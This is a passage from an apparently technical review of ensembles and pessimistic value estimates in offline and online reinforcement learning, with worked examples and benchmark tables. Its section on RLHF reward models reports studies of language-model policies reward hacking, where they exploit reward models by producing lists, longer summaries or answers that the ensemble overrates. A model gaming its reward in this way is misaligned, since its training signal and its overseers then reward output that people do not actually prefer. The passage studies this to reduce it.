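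Averaged over every possible pair of critics, the minimum of a pair lies between the minimum and the mean of the whole ensemble. Ten critics form 45 pairs. The lowest estimate is the minimum of nine pairs, so it gets 20% of the weight in the average. The second lowest is the minimum of eight pairs and gets about 18%, and the weights keep falling to zero for the highest estimate. The full minimum would give all the weight to the lowest estimate, and the mean would give 10% to each.

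On Ant, training became more stable as Chen's group increased N from 2 to 15, and M = 2 gave the best overall results. Larger values of M made the estimates too low and slowed learning. The group also tried fractional values such as M = 1.5, where half of the updates used one critic and the other half used the minimum of two.

With 20 updates per step, SAC's errors varied widely between states and actions. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low, but by a similar amount everywhere, which distorts the ranking of actions less. Averaging all the critics also gave more even errors than SAC, but REDQ learned faster than both. Choosing among five fixed pairs of critics worked about as well as drawing a new pair each time.

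Kuznetsov's group objected that the plain minimum allows only coarse adjustments, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and that it discards every estimate except the lowest. Their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), trains each critic to predict the distribution of possible returns and not just its average. Each of five critics represents this distribution with 25 values. TQC pools the 125 values, drops the highest few and builds the target from the rest. Dropping two per critic removes ten values, or 8% of the pool.

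The spread of these values includes randomness in the environment, so TQC lowers its estimates even where data are plentiful. For the earlier slot machine that pays 0 or 10, critics trained on many plays all estimate a value near 5, so taking the minimum subtracts almost nothing. If TQC drops the top 8% of the predicted payouts, the average of the rest is about 4.6, however many plays the critics were trained on. For the same reason, TQC can reduce overestimation with a single critic, while an ensemble minimum needs at least two.

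Kuznetsov and colleagues reported higher average returns for TQC than for SAC or TD3 on all five of their simulated robots. On the humanoid, TQC scored 9,540, compared with 7,760 for SAC and 5,400 for TD3. But they chose how many values to drop separately for each task. TQC did best on Hopper with five values dropped per critic and on HalfCheetah with none dropped. It still beat SAC on HalfCheetah by 18,090 to 12,410, so its advantage there came from other changes, such as larger networks, more critics and predicting the whole distribution. HalfCheetah was also the robot on which TD3 scored slightly higher without its minimum.

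The experiments also tested whether some critics are consistently too optimistic. For a typical state and action, 35% of the dropped values came from the critic with the most and 9% from the critic with the fewest. But averaged over all the data, each critic accounted for about a fifth. The most optimistic critic varied with the state and action, so permanently removing one critic would not have solved the problem.

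### Learning the penalty, or making it stricter

*Generalized Pessimism Learning*, a method from Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts its caution during training. It values an action at

mean estimate − β × average gap between pairs of critics.

With two critics and β = 0.5, this is the ordinary minimum. If β stays at 0.5 as critics are added, the average penalty for Gaussian estimates stays at 0.56σ, because the average gap between two critics does not change.

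The algorithm then learns β. After each batch, it compares the targets, which depend on the current policy's next actions, with the critics' estimates for the actions in the replay buffer. If the targets average 11 and the estimates average 10.5, the algorithm treats the difference as overestimation and raises β. If the targets are lower, it reduces β. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, an earlier method, instead adjusts its penalty based on recent returns.

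This comparison assumes that the critics' estimates for stored actions are unbiased. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this may be false, because the critics learn from the same targets that the algorithm is checking. If an overestimate has already spread to the estimates for stored actions, the difference may be too small to reveal it. In their tests, the method still worked well from a range of starting values for β.

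They argue that no fixed penalty can work throughout training. In ten runs with no penalty and ten with β = 0.5, the bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds. After 100,000 steps, the learned penalty gave average returns of 5,155 on the humanoid task and 4,933 on Ant, compared with 1,460 and 3,160 for REDQ. The new method also used a different critic network, though that change produced only small gains in separate tests.

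Cetin and Celiktutan also tried making the actor less cautious early in training by subtracting from β an amount that shrank from 0.5 to zero. This encouraged the actor to try actions on which the critics disagreed. On 12 tasks that agents had to learn from images, the learned penalty raised the average score at 1.5 million frames from 545 to 620. Adding the early optimism raised it to 640.

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, made the target stricter than the minimum. Their method, Ensemble Std, subtracts a further penalty:

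target = r + γ · [minimum − α × standard deviation].

With estimates of 10 and 12 and α = 0.2, the bracket equals 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 9.8. For two critics with Gaussian estimates, the total penalty averages about 0.7σ, compared with 0.56σ for the minimum of two critics and 0.85σ for the minimum of three. Setting α to 0.2 therefore adds less caution than a third critic would.

Soffair and Katz tested this setting on six simulated robots, where it improved average returns by 18.5% when added to TD3 and by 18.8% when added to SAC. With α = 1, the gains fell to 9.0% and 14.0%. Results differed greatly between tasks. More than half of the gain over TD3 came from Ant, where plain TD3 averaged 3,800 with a standard deviation of 4,100 across five seeds. The method lowered SAC's average on the same robot from 6,300 to 4,500.

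Greater caution may not explain all of the improvement either. Ensemble Std makes the targets more cautious than SAC's but the actor less cautious, because the actor learns from the critics' mean rather than their minimum.

Soffair and Katz also tested the penalty on fixed datasets, adding it to a version of TD3 that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. The best α was 1 for data from random policies, with an average gain of 11.8%, and 0.1 for medium-quality data, with a gain of 4.3%. They concluded that poorer data require more caution, but the pattern is weak. On the random data, α = 0.2 did almost as well as 1, and the best setting for expert data was 0.5, higher than for medium-quality data.

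## Many critics on a fixed dataset: disagreement and shared errors

In online learning, taking the minimum over more than a few critics often slowed training or made it unstable. With a fixed dataset, the extra caution may help more, because the agent can't discover an overestimate by trying the action. An and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea by increasing the number of critics in soft actor-critic from two to N and training it on D4RL's datasets with no other offline correction.

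### SAC-N

Earlier offline methods had also used the smaller of two critics' estimates, but only alongside another safeguard. Several kept the policy close to the behaviour policy, which usually requires estimating that policy first. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest method on D4RL at the time, adds a term to the critic's training that lowers its estimates for the actions a value-maximizing policy would choose and raises them for the actions in the dataset. SAC-N drops these safeguards and relies only on the minimum over its critics. Like SAC, it uses the minimum in both the critics' shared target and the actor's objective.

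The method works only if the critics disagree more about unseen actions than about actions in the dataset. Training tends to produce this difference because the loss trains all N critics towards the same targets for recorded actions, but not for unseen ones.

An's group checked this by training ten critics on HalfCheetah's medium data. They measured how far the minimum estimate fell below the mean for actions from the behaviour policy and for random actions. The drop was much larger for random actions throughout training, and so was the standard deviation of the estimates. Adding critics widened the gap between the two kinds of action, as the c(N) formula predicts.

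The table shows normalized scores on some of the 18 datasets, averaged over four seeds. The CQL scores come from An's own runs.

| Dataset | SAC, two critics | CQL | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 |
| Hopper random | 9.9 | 5.3 | 31.3 | 500 |
| Hopper medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 |
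| Hopper medium-replay | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 | 200 |
| Walker2d medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| Walker2d expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 |
| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | |

With two critics, SAC fails almost completely on most of the Hopper and Walker2d data. With more critics, the same algorithm beats CQL on average, mostly on data from weak or mixed policies, since expert data leaves little room for improvement. SAC-N's policies also chose actions further from those in the dataset than CQL's did, which fits An's argument that a penalty based on uncertainty can spare an unseen action when the critics agree on its value.

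More critics did not help CQL in the same way. On Hopper's medium data, its score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100. CQL already lowers its estimates for unseen actions, and a larger ensemble lowers them further.

SAC-N did badly on a much smaller dataset of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, or 5,000 transitions in total. It scored 9.5, while simply imitating the demonstrations scored 25.8.

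Hopper needed far more critics than the other robots, between 200 and 500 in the reported runs. The number also depended on the data. On the medium-replay and full-replay datasets, which contain a policy's whole training history, five critics or fewer would have been enough. Training time grows much more slowly than the number of critics, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. With 500 critics, 1,000 training steps took 44 seconds, compared with 38 for CQL and 21 for two-critic SAC, though memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

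### Directions in which the critics agree

An and colleagues traced the large number of critics needed on Hopper to the slopes of the critics' estimates. A critic's action-gradient is the direction in which a small change to the action raises its estimate fastest. If the gradients at a dataset action point roughly the same way, the critics will still agree some distance along that direction, where there may be no data.

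Suppose a robot has two motors, and three critics all value a dataset action at 10. Their gradients, each of length 1, are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The table shows what they predict if either motor's torque changes by 1.

| Change to the action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Motor 1 up by 1 | 11 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Motor 2 up by 1 | 10 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

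The minimum discourages the change to motor 2, but an actor trained on it will still increase the torque in motor 1.

The general calculation starts from the same assumption, that the critics agree exactly at a dataset action a. Consider the action a + kw, a small distance k away in the direction w, where w has length 1. If gⱼ is critic j's gradient, then to a first approximation

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k (w · gⱼ).

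The first term is the same for every critic, so only the second contributes to the variance:

Var[Qⱼ(s, a + kw)] ≈ k² wᵀVw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Disagreement grows as the action moves away from the data, but at a rate that depends on the direction. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.09 for motor 1 and 0.49 for motor 2.

An's group then proved that similar gradients always leave such a gap. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε (where 1 means the same direction), and actions have d dimensions, then in at least one direction the variance is no more than

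(1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k²ε.

Every gradient has length 1, so the variances of the gradients along d perpendicular directions add up to 1 − |ḡ|², where ḡ is the mean gradient. When the gradients are similar, their mean has length close to 1, which keeps this total below ε(N − 1)/N. The smallest of the d variances can't exceed their average, which explains the factor 1/d.

With 50 critics, three action dimensions, ε = 0.1 and k = 1, the bound on the variance is 0.033, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18. Taking the minimum of the 50 critics would then subtract about 0.4. If the low-variance direction follows the critics' shared slope, their estimates rise by nearly 1, so the penalty is too small to stop the actor. The low-variance direction is likely to follow that slope, because gradients of equal length that point almost the same way differ mainly perpendicular to their shared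 direction. Real gradients also vary in length, which the proof does not account for.

On Hopper's medium data, SAC-N earned higher returns when the two least similar critic gradients in the ensemble were less alike. This alone is weak evidence that dissimilar gradients raise returns, because a larger ensemble has more pairs and tends to contain a less similar one by chance. A better test holds the number of critics fixed and changes only their gradients.

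### EDAC

Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) makes that change. Ideally it would increase the variance in whichever direction has the least, but computing this during training is expensive. An's group increased the total variance instead. Since the total is 1 − |ḡ|², this means making the mean gradient shorter, which is the same as making the gradients less similar on average. EDAC therefore adds to the critics' loss, at the dataset's actions,

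(η/(N − 1)) · sum over i ≠ j of cos(gᵢ, gⱼ),

where η sets the strength of the term. With η = 0, EDAC is SAC-N. If the three gradients in the example pointed 120° apart, any change of size 1 would lower at least one critic's estimate by 0.5 or more, so the minimum would fall in every direction.

With 50 critics on Hopper, the scores were:

| Dataset | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
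| Random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Medium-expert | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

On the medium and expert data, 50 critics fail without the term and reach expert level with it, which strongly supports the diagnosis. On medium-replay data the term is unnecessary, probably because the dataset contains a variety of actions. On random data, any amount of it makes performance worse, because a good policy has to move away from the recorded actions and diverse gradients lower the estimated value of every such move. For the main comparison, An's group switched the term off on the random data for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

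Over all 18 datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2, barely above SAC-N's 84.5, but with a much smaller ensemble. Its reported runs used 50 critics on Hopper and ten on the other robots, though An's group said Hopper needs fewer than 50. On the human pen demonstrations, EDAC scored 52.1 with 20 critics, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N.

A more obvious way to make critics disagree is to reward them for giving different estimates. An's group tried this on Walker2d's expert data. The estimates exploded when the reward was weak and fell far too low when it was strong. In one run, the standard deviation of the critics' estimates was 15.1 for random actions but also 10.6 for actions in the data, and the policy's return was only 368. With EDAC, the standard deviation was 10.5 for random actions and 1.2 for actions in the data, and the return was 5,236. The useful quantity is the difference in disagreement between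 unseen and recorded actions. EDAC increases it by changing the slopes of the critics' estimates at recorded actions without pushing the estimates there apart.

### Errors that every critic shares

EDAC makes critics disagree more, but they can still all be wrong in the same direction. To separate the two problems, write critic j's estimate as

Qⱼ = true value + b + eⱼ,

where b is a common error, the same for every critic, and eⱼ is a private error. Suppose the private errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Taking the minimum leaves b untouched, so

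expected minimum = true value + b − c(N) · σ.

If ten critics share an error of +3, and each also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble minimum is still too high by an average of 3 − 1.54, or about 1.5.

Adding critics lowers the minimum only slowly. Cancelling a common error of 3 would take about 450 critics, and an ensemble of that size would undervalue by 3 any action that has the same private deviation and no common error. The two kinds of action can't be distinguished by how much the critics disagree, because the standard deviation is 1 for both. Averaging more critics doesn't remove the common error either, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the true value plus the common error b.

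SAC-N's critics share a training target as well as data and network design, and the 
shared target is another source of common error. If the minimum of the critics' estimates is 1.5 too high in some state, every critic learns a target for the preceding state that is 1.5γ too high. Individual critics' errors in one state can therefore become an error that all the critics share in the state before.

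A policy trained on the minimum will also favour actions with positive common errors, even if common errors average zero across actions. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and both the common error of each action and the private errors of its ten critics have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the action with the highest minimum, that action's common error will average a little over 2, and its minimum will be about 1.3 too high. The ensemble still helps, since a single critic would have led to an overestimate of 3.5. But the selection now favours actions that the critics overvalue together, because the minimum filters out many of those that only some critics overvalue. An actor that follows the gradient of the minimum does this gradually, moving in directions where the common error b rises faster than c(N)σ.

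Designers can try to make the critics less alike so that they share fewer errors. The usual method is to initialize each critic with separate random parameters. This changes how each network extrapolates, but the networks may still all err in the same direction.

Resampling gives each critic its own random selection of the data. A lucky outcome then appears more often in some selections than in others, so part of the error it causes shows up as disagreement between the critics. But resampling can't add actions that are missing from the dataset, and each critic may learn from fewer distinct examples.

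Randomized priors, which An and colleagues mention as related work from 2018, give each critic a fixed random network whose output is added to that of its trainable network. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one, so the critics agree. Elsewhere it isn't trained to do so, and the random networks keep the critics' estimates apart. In the earlier calculation, a prior that doubled the private deviation from 1 to 2 would increase the penalty to 3.1, enough to offset the common error of 3. But the prior wouldn't remove that error, and it would also undervalue a good unseen action by 3.1.

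### Reward models as a test case

Language-model training directly tests whether an ensemble stays reliable when a policy optimizes its estimates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model, acting as the policy, then learns to write responses with high predicted reward. It can also learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimization. The reward models in these experiments stay fixed while the policy learns, so their errors don't spread through targets as critics' errors do.

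Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained language model. The five differed only in random seed, which set the starting parameters of the output layer and the order of the examples. The researchers compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, both labelling the training data and scoring the final responses. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

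They argued that the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. This condition is hard to meet when members share errors. If the shared error is an overestimate of 3 and the members' private errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one member meets the condition for a given response is about 1.3% with ten members and 49% with 500.

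The condition seems to have held often enough in the experiments. The first set used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With noisy labels, using the mean of the five models led to overoptimization as n grew towards 12,500, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three rules achieved a higher final gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

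Reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when variance was penalized. So the policy trained on the mean did move towards responses on which the models disagreed, and penalizing disagreement largely prevented this.

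Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with the same pretraining share errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, also with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. To test them under optimization, the researchers let one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. At the largest model size, the choosing model gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Scoring the picks with models that shared the chooser's pretraining therefore exposed only about half as much overestimation as scoring them with models that didn't.

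Ensembles with separate pretraining also produced better responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat the original model's, as judged by a larger reward model. Each ensemble has five members of the largest size.

| Reward model | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
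| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean beat the minimum in all four comparisons. The minimum was slightly ahead only with the smallest models on the summaries, where the researchers suspected that the reward models' variance was a bigger problem. Training on comparisons between responses determines only the difference between their rewards, so each model can add any constant to all its rewards for a prompt. Before they could use the minimum, the researchers had to add a term that pulls the rewards towards zero, so that the lowest one is meaningful.

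In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, halving the penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the larger model's rating of the responses from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. For ensembles that used the mean, the rating fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with shared pretraining and from 1.75 to 1.22 with separate pretraining. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean of the separately pretrained ensemble gave a lower rating at the halved penalty, 0.64 instead of 1.22.

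Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that got past the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the dialogue responses in the human data, but about half of the policy's responses after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. These results are for rewards averaged across the ensemble. Only three of the five members, used alone, raised the share of lists to about 50%, so using the minimum might have reduced that exploit more. But every member led to longer summaries, and a minimum preserves any preference that all its members share.

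The two studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. Coste's gold model defines the true reward, so any bad behaviour it scores highly counts as an improvement. Eisenstein's group found more reward hacking when they replaced their usual judge with a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a 2024 paper on reward models that share most of their weights, again favoured the minimum over the mean, so the choice between the two rules remains open.

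More recent work has tried other ways to make the members differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment did not test taking the minimum judgement, but it shows that a policy can exploit an ensemble whose members come from different developers.

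*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains each ensemble member on a different part of the dataset and optimizes the lowest reward. This makes errors from random labels more independent, but not errors from a preference that runs through all the data. Earlier results with resampled data were weak. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble's disagreement to choose new examples to label and did no better than choosing at random. They suspected this was because their reward models shared one pretrained model. *Evaluator Ensembles* concludes that different seeds or models do not guarantee different errors once a policy has optimized against them.

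*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps. It bounds the loss in true reward by the distance between the ensemble's average and the true reward. Averaging reduces this distance by cancelling errors that differ between members, so an error shared by all of them would limit how far it can shrink.

Other proposals drop the ensemble rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a separate uncertainty estimate from one reward model's score, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) has the reward model predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. Either method could catch an error that all members of an ensemble share, but only if it assigns high uncertainty to the affected responses.

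### Does the minimum penalize the wrong things?

Disagreement among critics doesn't reveal the errors they share. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) argue in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it also picks up randomness in the environment, which it should ignore, and that ensembles such as SAC-N often confuse this randomness with a lack of data.

Critics can disagree more about one action than another because its rewards are random, even when the dataset covers both equally. Suppose one slot machine always pays 5, another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the dataset has four plays of each, including two wins on the second. If ten critics each learn from four plays resampled from each machine's data, they will all value the first machine at 5. Their estimates for the second will vary, and the lowest of the ten will average about 1.4. Some of this caution is justified,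 because the average is harder to estimate from four random payouts than from four identical ones. SAC-N doesn't resample, so its critics would all learn from the same four payouts and could agree on 5 for both machines.

Chenreddy and Delage cite earlier work to support this criticism. None of their experiments varies the randomness while keeping the amount of data fixed, so it remains unclear how much this confusion harms SAC-N.

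Their experiments bear more directly on a second objection, that the minimum is taken separately for each action. Suppose critic 1 values two actions at 10 and 0, critic 2 values them at 0 and 10, and the policy chooses each half the time. SAC-N values both actions, and therefore the policy, at 0, although each critic values the policy at 5. Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, instead defines a set of plausible combinations of action values in each state and uses the combination that gives the policy its lowest value.

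SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box, so every action can have its lowest value at once. A second version allows only the action values that a single critic gives together, and mixtures of these, which gives 5 in the example. A third fits an ellipsoid around the critics' estimates, using their correlations. The first two versions give the same value for a policy that always takes the same action in a state, so the second can have an advantage only when the policy mixes actions. All three sets come from the same critics, so an error that the critics share shifts the whole set.

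The researchers tested these versions on tasks with few possible actions, using data from behaviour policies with different attitudes to risk. The table gives average normalized returns. In these runs, the ellipsoid covered 90% of the critics' estimates, so it could exclude outliers.

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | Critics' own combinations | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
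| RiverSwim, 1,000 per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Machine replacement, 10 per state | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Machine replacement, 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The advantage over SAC-N is largest when data are scarce and mostly disappears as the dataset grows. On RiverSwim's smallest dataset, an ellipsoid that covered all the critics scored 55, while one that covered 90% of them scored 60, because fully including the most extreme critics made the agent too cautious.

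Chenreddy and Delage also replaced the ensemble with a single network that has a randomized prior. The network takes a random input along with the state and gives different estimates for different inputs. A fixed random component keeps these estimates different where data are missing. On LunarLander, this version took 0.10 seconds per round of training, against 0.35 for SAC-N, and scored 97 with 1,000 transitions. It also beat SAC-N on all five Atari games they tried, including Hero (58 to 38) and Seaquest (49 to 33). CQL scored higher on Breakout and Pong.

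## Taking the minimum at every step or only at the end

SAC-N trains all its critics towards one target, which already contains the lowest estimate for the next state, so caution enters at every step of a plan. An ensemble can also postpone it. Each critic then learns from its own estimate of the next state, and the agent compares the critics only when it updates the policy. The target for critic i is one of these:

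shared: r + γ · min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′)

independent: r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′).

In the earlier example from TD3, the critics valued the next state at 10 and 12, and both trained towards a shared target of 10.9. With independent targets, one would train towards 10.9 and the other towards 12.88. With either kind of target, the actor can maximize the critics' minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

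### When the critics disagree about timing

Suppose two critics hold different hypotheses about a plan with two steps, and ignore discounting.

| | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With independent targets, both critics value the plan at 10, so the minimum is 10. With shared targets, the estimates for step 2 are 0 and 10, and both critics use the lower one when valuing the plan from step 1. Critic A then values the plan at 10 + 0 and critic B at 0 + 0, so the minimum is 0. The agent would choose a guaranteed reward of 1 over the plan, even though the plan is worth 10 under both hypotheses. The plan would return 0 only if B were right about the first step and A about the second, which contradicts both hypotheses.

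Such a mixed world is possible if the evidence about the two steps is separate, but it becomes less likely as the plan gets longer. Suppose ten critics each estimate the rewards of a 100-step plan, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 at every step. Taking the minimum at each step lowers the estimate by 1.54 on average, or 154 over the whole plan. Each critic's total has a standard deviation of only 10, because its errors partly cancel, so taking the minimum at the end lowers the estimate by only about 15. The two rules give the same value only if the same critic is the most pessimistic at every step.

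If the critics are exact tables, with a separate entry for every state and action, taking the minimum at every step is never less cautious than taking it only at the end. At the last step, the minimum is no higher than any critic's own estimate. One step earlier, each critic adds its own expected reward to that minimum instead of to its own estimate, so the result can't be higher than it would have been otherwise. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

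### How a lower target can raise an estimate

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state and action, so changing the target for one pair also changes the estimates for others. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that, as a result, giving every ensemble member the same pessimistic targets can produce an optimistic estimate.

Lowering the target for one action can raise a critic's estimate for another. Suppose a critic fits a straight line to two recorded torques, 1 and 2, whose targets are 10 and 12. It predicts 14 for a torque of 3. If pessimism lowers the first target to 8, the line becomes steeper and the prediction for a torque of 3 rises to 16. In general, that prediction is twice the second target minus the first, so lowering the first target raises it.

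The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random starting parameters. They evaluate a fixed, deterministic policy on a fixed dataset, and the lower confidence bound is the mean minus one standard deviation. After many rounds of training, the bounds for the policy's next actions are

independent: M − √E[(Bu)²]

shared: M − B√E[u²],

where B = I + γC + γ²C² + … and M = BCR. The squares and roots apply to each entry separately, and E averages over the critics' random starts. The full formula has one more term, which shrinks to zero if γ‖C‖ is below 1, where ‖C‖ is the most that C can stretch a vector.

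The matrix C describes how the network generalizes. Each row is for a next state in the dataset paired with the policy's action there, and each column is for a recorded state-action pair. Each entry is the change in the estimate for the row's pair when the target for the column's pair rises by 1. If the values were stored in a table instead of a network, an entry would be 1 where the two pairs match and 0 elsewhere. For the straight line, the row for a torque of 3 is (−1, 2).

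M is the ensemble's average estimate without pessimism. To compute it, C carries the recorded rewards R over to the next actions, and B adds the discounted effects of later steps. The vector u is what remains of a critic's random starting function at the next actions after training has fitted the recorded actions. It tends to be large where the data determine little, so the critics disagree there.

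The two bounds differ only in the order of operations. Independent targets sum each critic's deviations along the policy's path and then take the standard deviation across critics. Shared targets take the standard deviation at each step and then sum the results. If B has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. This parallels the result for tables.

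Negative entries in C break the pattern. With two transitions and γ = 0.5, suppose the entries of u have standard deviations of 1 after transition 1 and 4 after transition 2, and the only non-zero entry of C is −1.5. Raising transition 2's target by 1 then lowers the estimate after transition 1 by 1.5. Shared targets lower transition 2's target by 0.5 × 4 = 2, which raises the estimate after transition 1 by 3. The final penalty subtracts only 1 from that estimate, so the intended lower bound ends up 2 above M.

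With independent targets, the disagreement about transition 2 carries back to the earlier estimate as a standard deviation of 3. If it is uncorrelated with the local disagreement, which has a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is √10, so the bound is about 3.2 below M. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate. But if all the critics share an overestimate, the bound can still be above the true value.

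### How easily the bonus appears

To check that the problem did not depend on infinite width, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics, which obey the same formulas. States and actions each had 30 dimensions and came from a normal distribution. Each dataset held five episodes of five steps, γ was 0.5, and the policy under evaluation repeated the previous recorded action in each next state. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which γ‖C‖ was 1 or more, because training can then diverge under either rule. In 221 of the remaining runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one next action.

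A run counted if it had at least one such action out of 25, so the result does not mean that 22% of estimates were optimistic. The datasets were also tiny, with 25 transitions in 60 dimensions.

In another experiment, the same group deleted all data from the middle third of a line along which a policy moved steadily right towards a reward. Independent critics disagreed most about starting points from which the policy would have to cross the gap. But shared targets also approximated the independent critics' lower bound reasonably well. In the version closest to the theorem, the critics' disagreement almost vanished as the networks became wider, while a different way of scaling the parameters preserved it. The theorem's networks are therefore an imperfect guide to the networks people train.

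### MSG

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), the method that Ghasemipour's group built on this result, gives each critic its own target and its own target network. The actor maximizes

mean estimate + β × standard deviation,

with β set to −4 or −8 in the D4RL experiments. This is a large penalty. For independent Gaussian estimates, the minimum of 64 critics is only about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and reaching 4 would take nearly 20,000 critics. MSG can afford a large multiple because it does not put the penalty into the targets, where it would accumulate.

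MSG can also add a term like CQL's to the critics' loss, with weight α. In experiments, this term was necessary for narrow data, such as an expert's trajectories, because an ensemble trained without bad actions can't predict their consequences, however large it is. The term also helped on Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can make the robot fall.

The main test was AntMaze, where the robot's recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join parts of different runs into a route to the goal. The only reward is 1 at the goal, so the normalized score is effectively the success rate in percent. The table compares MSG with the published scores of implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating unseen actions during training.

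| Dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics | β and α with 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 | −4, 0.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 | −4, 1 |
| medium-play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 | −4, 0.5 |
| medium-diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | −4, 0.5 |
| large-play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 | −8, 0 |
| large-diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 | −8, 0.1 |

The gain from 64 critics is largest in the large mazes. On large-play, the result with 64 critics does not depend on the CQL term, since α was 0, but the best run with four critics used an α of 0.5. The four-critic run's lead over IQL on large-play is uncertain because its score has a standard deviation of 14.7 and Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the best of eight settings for each dataset.

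*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a different kind of policy and also found that larger ensembles help on AntMaze. When the ensemble grew from one critic to 64, the score on large-play rose from 48.2 to 81.2, and the average over four datasets rose from 56.1 to 85.2.

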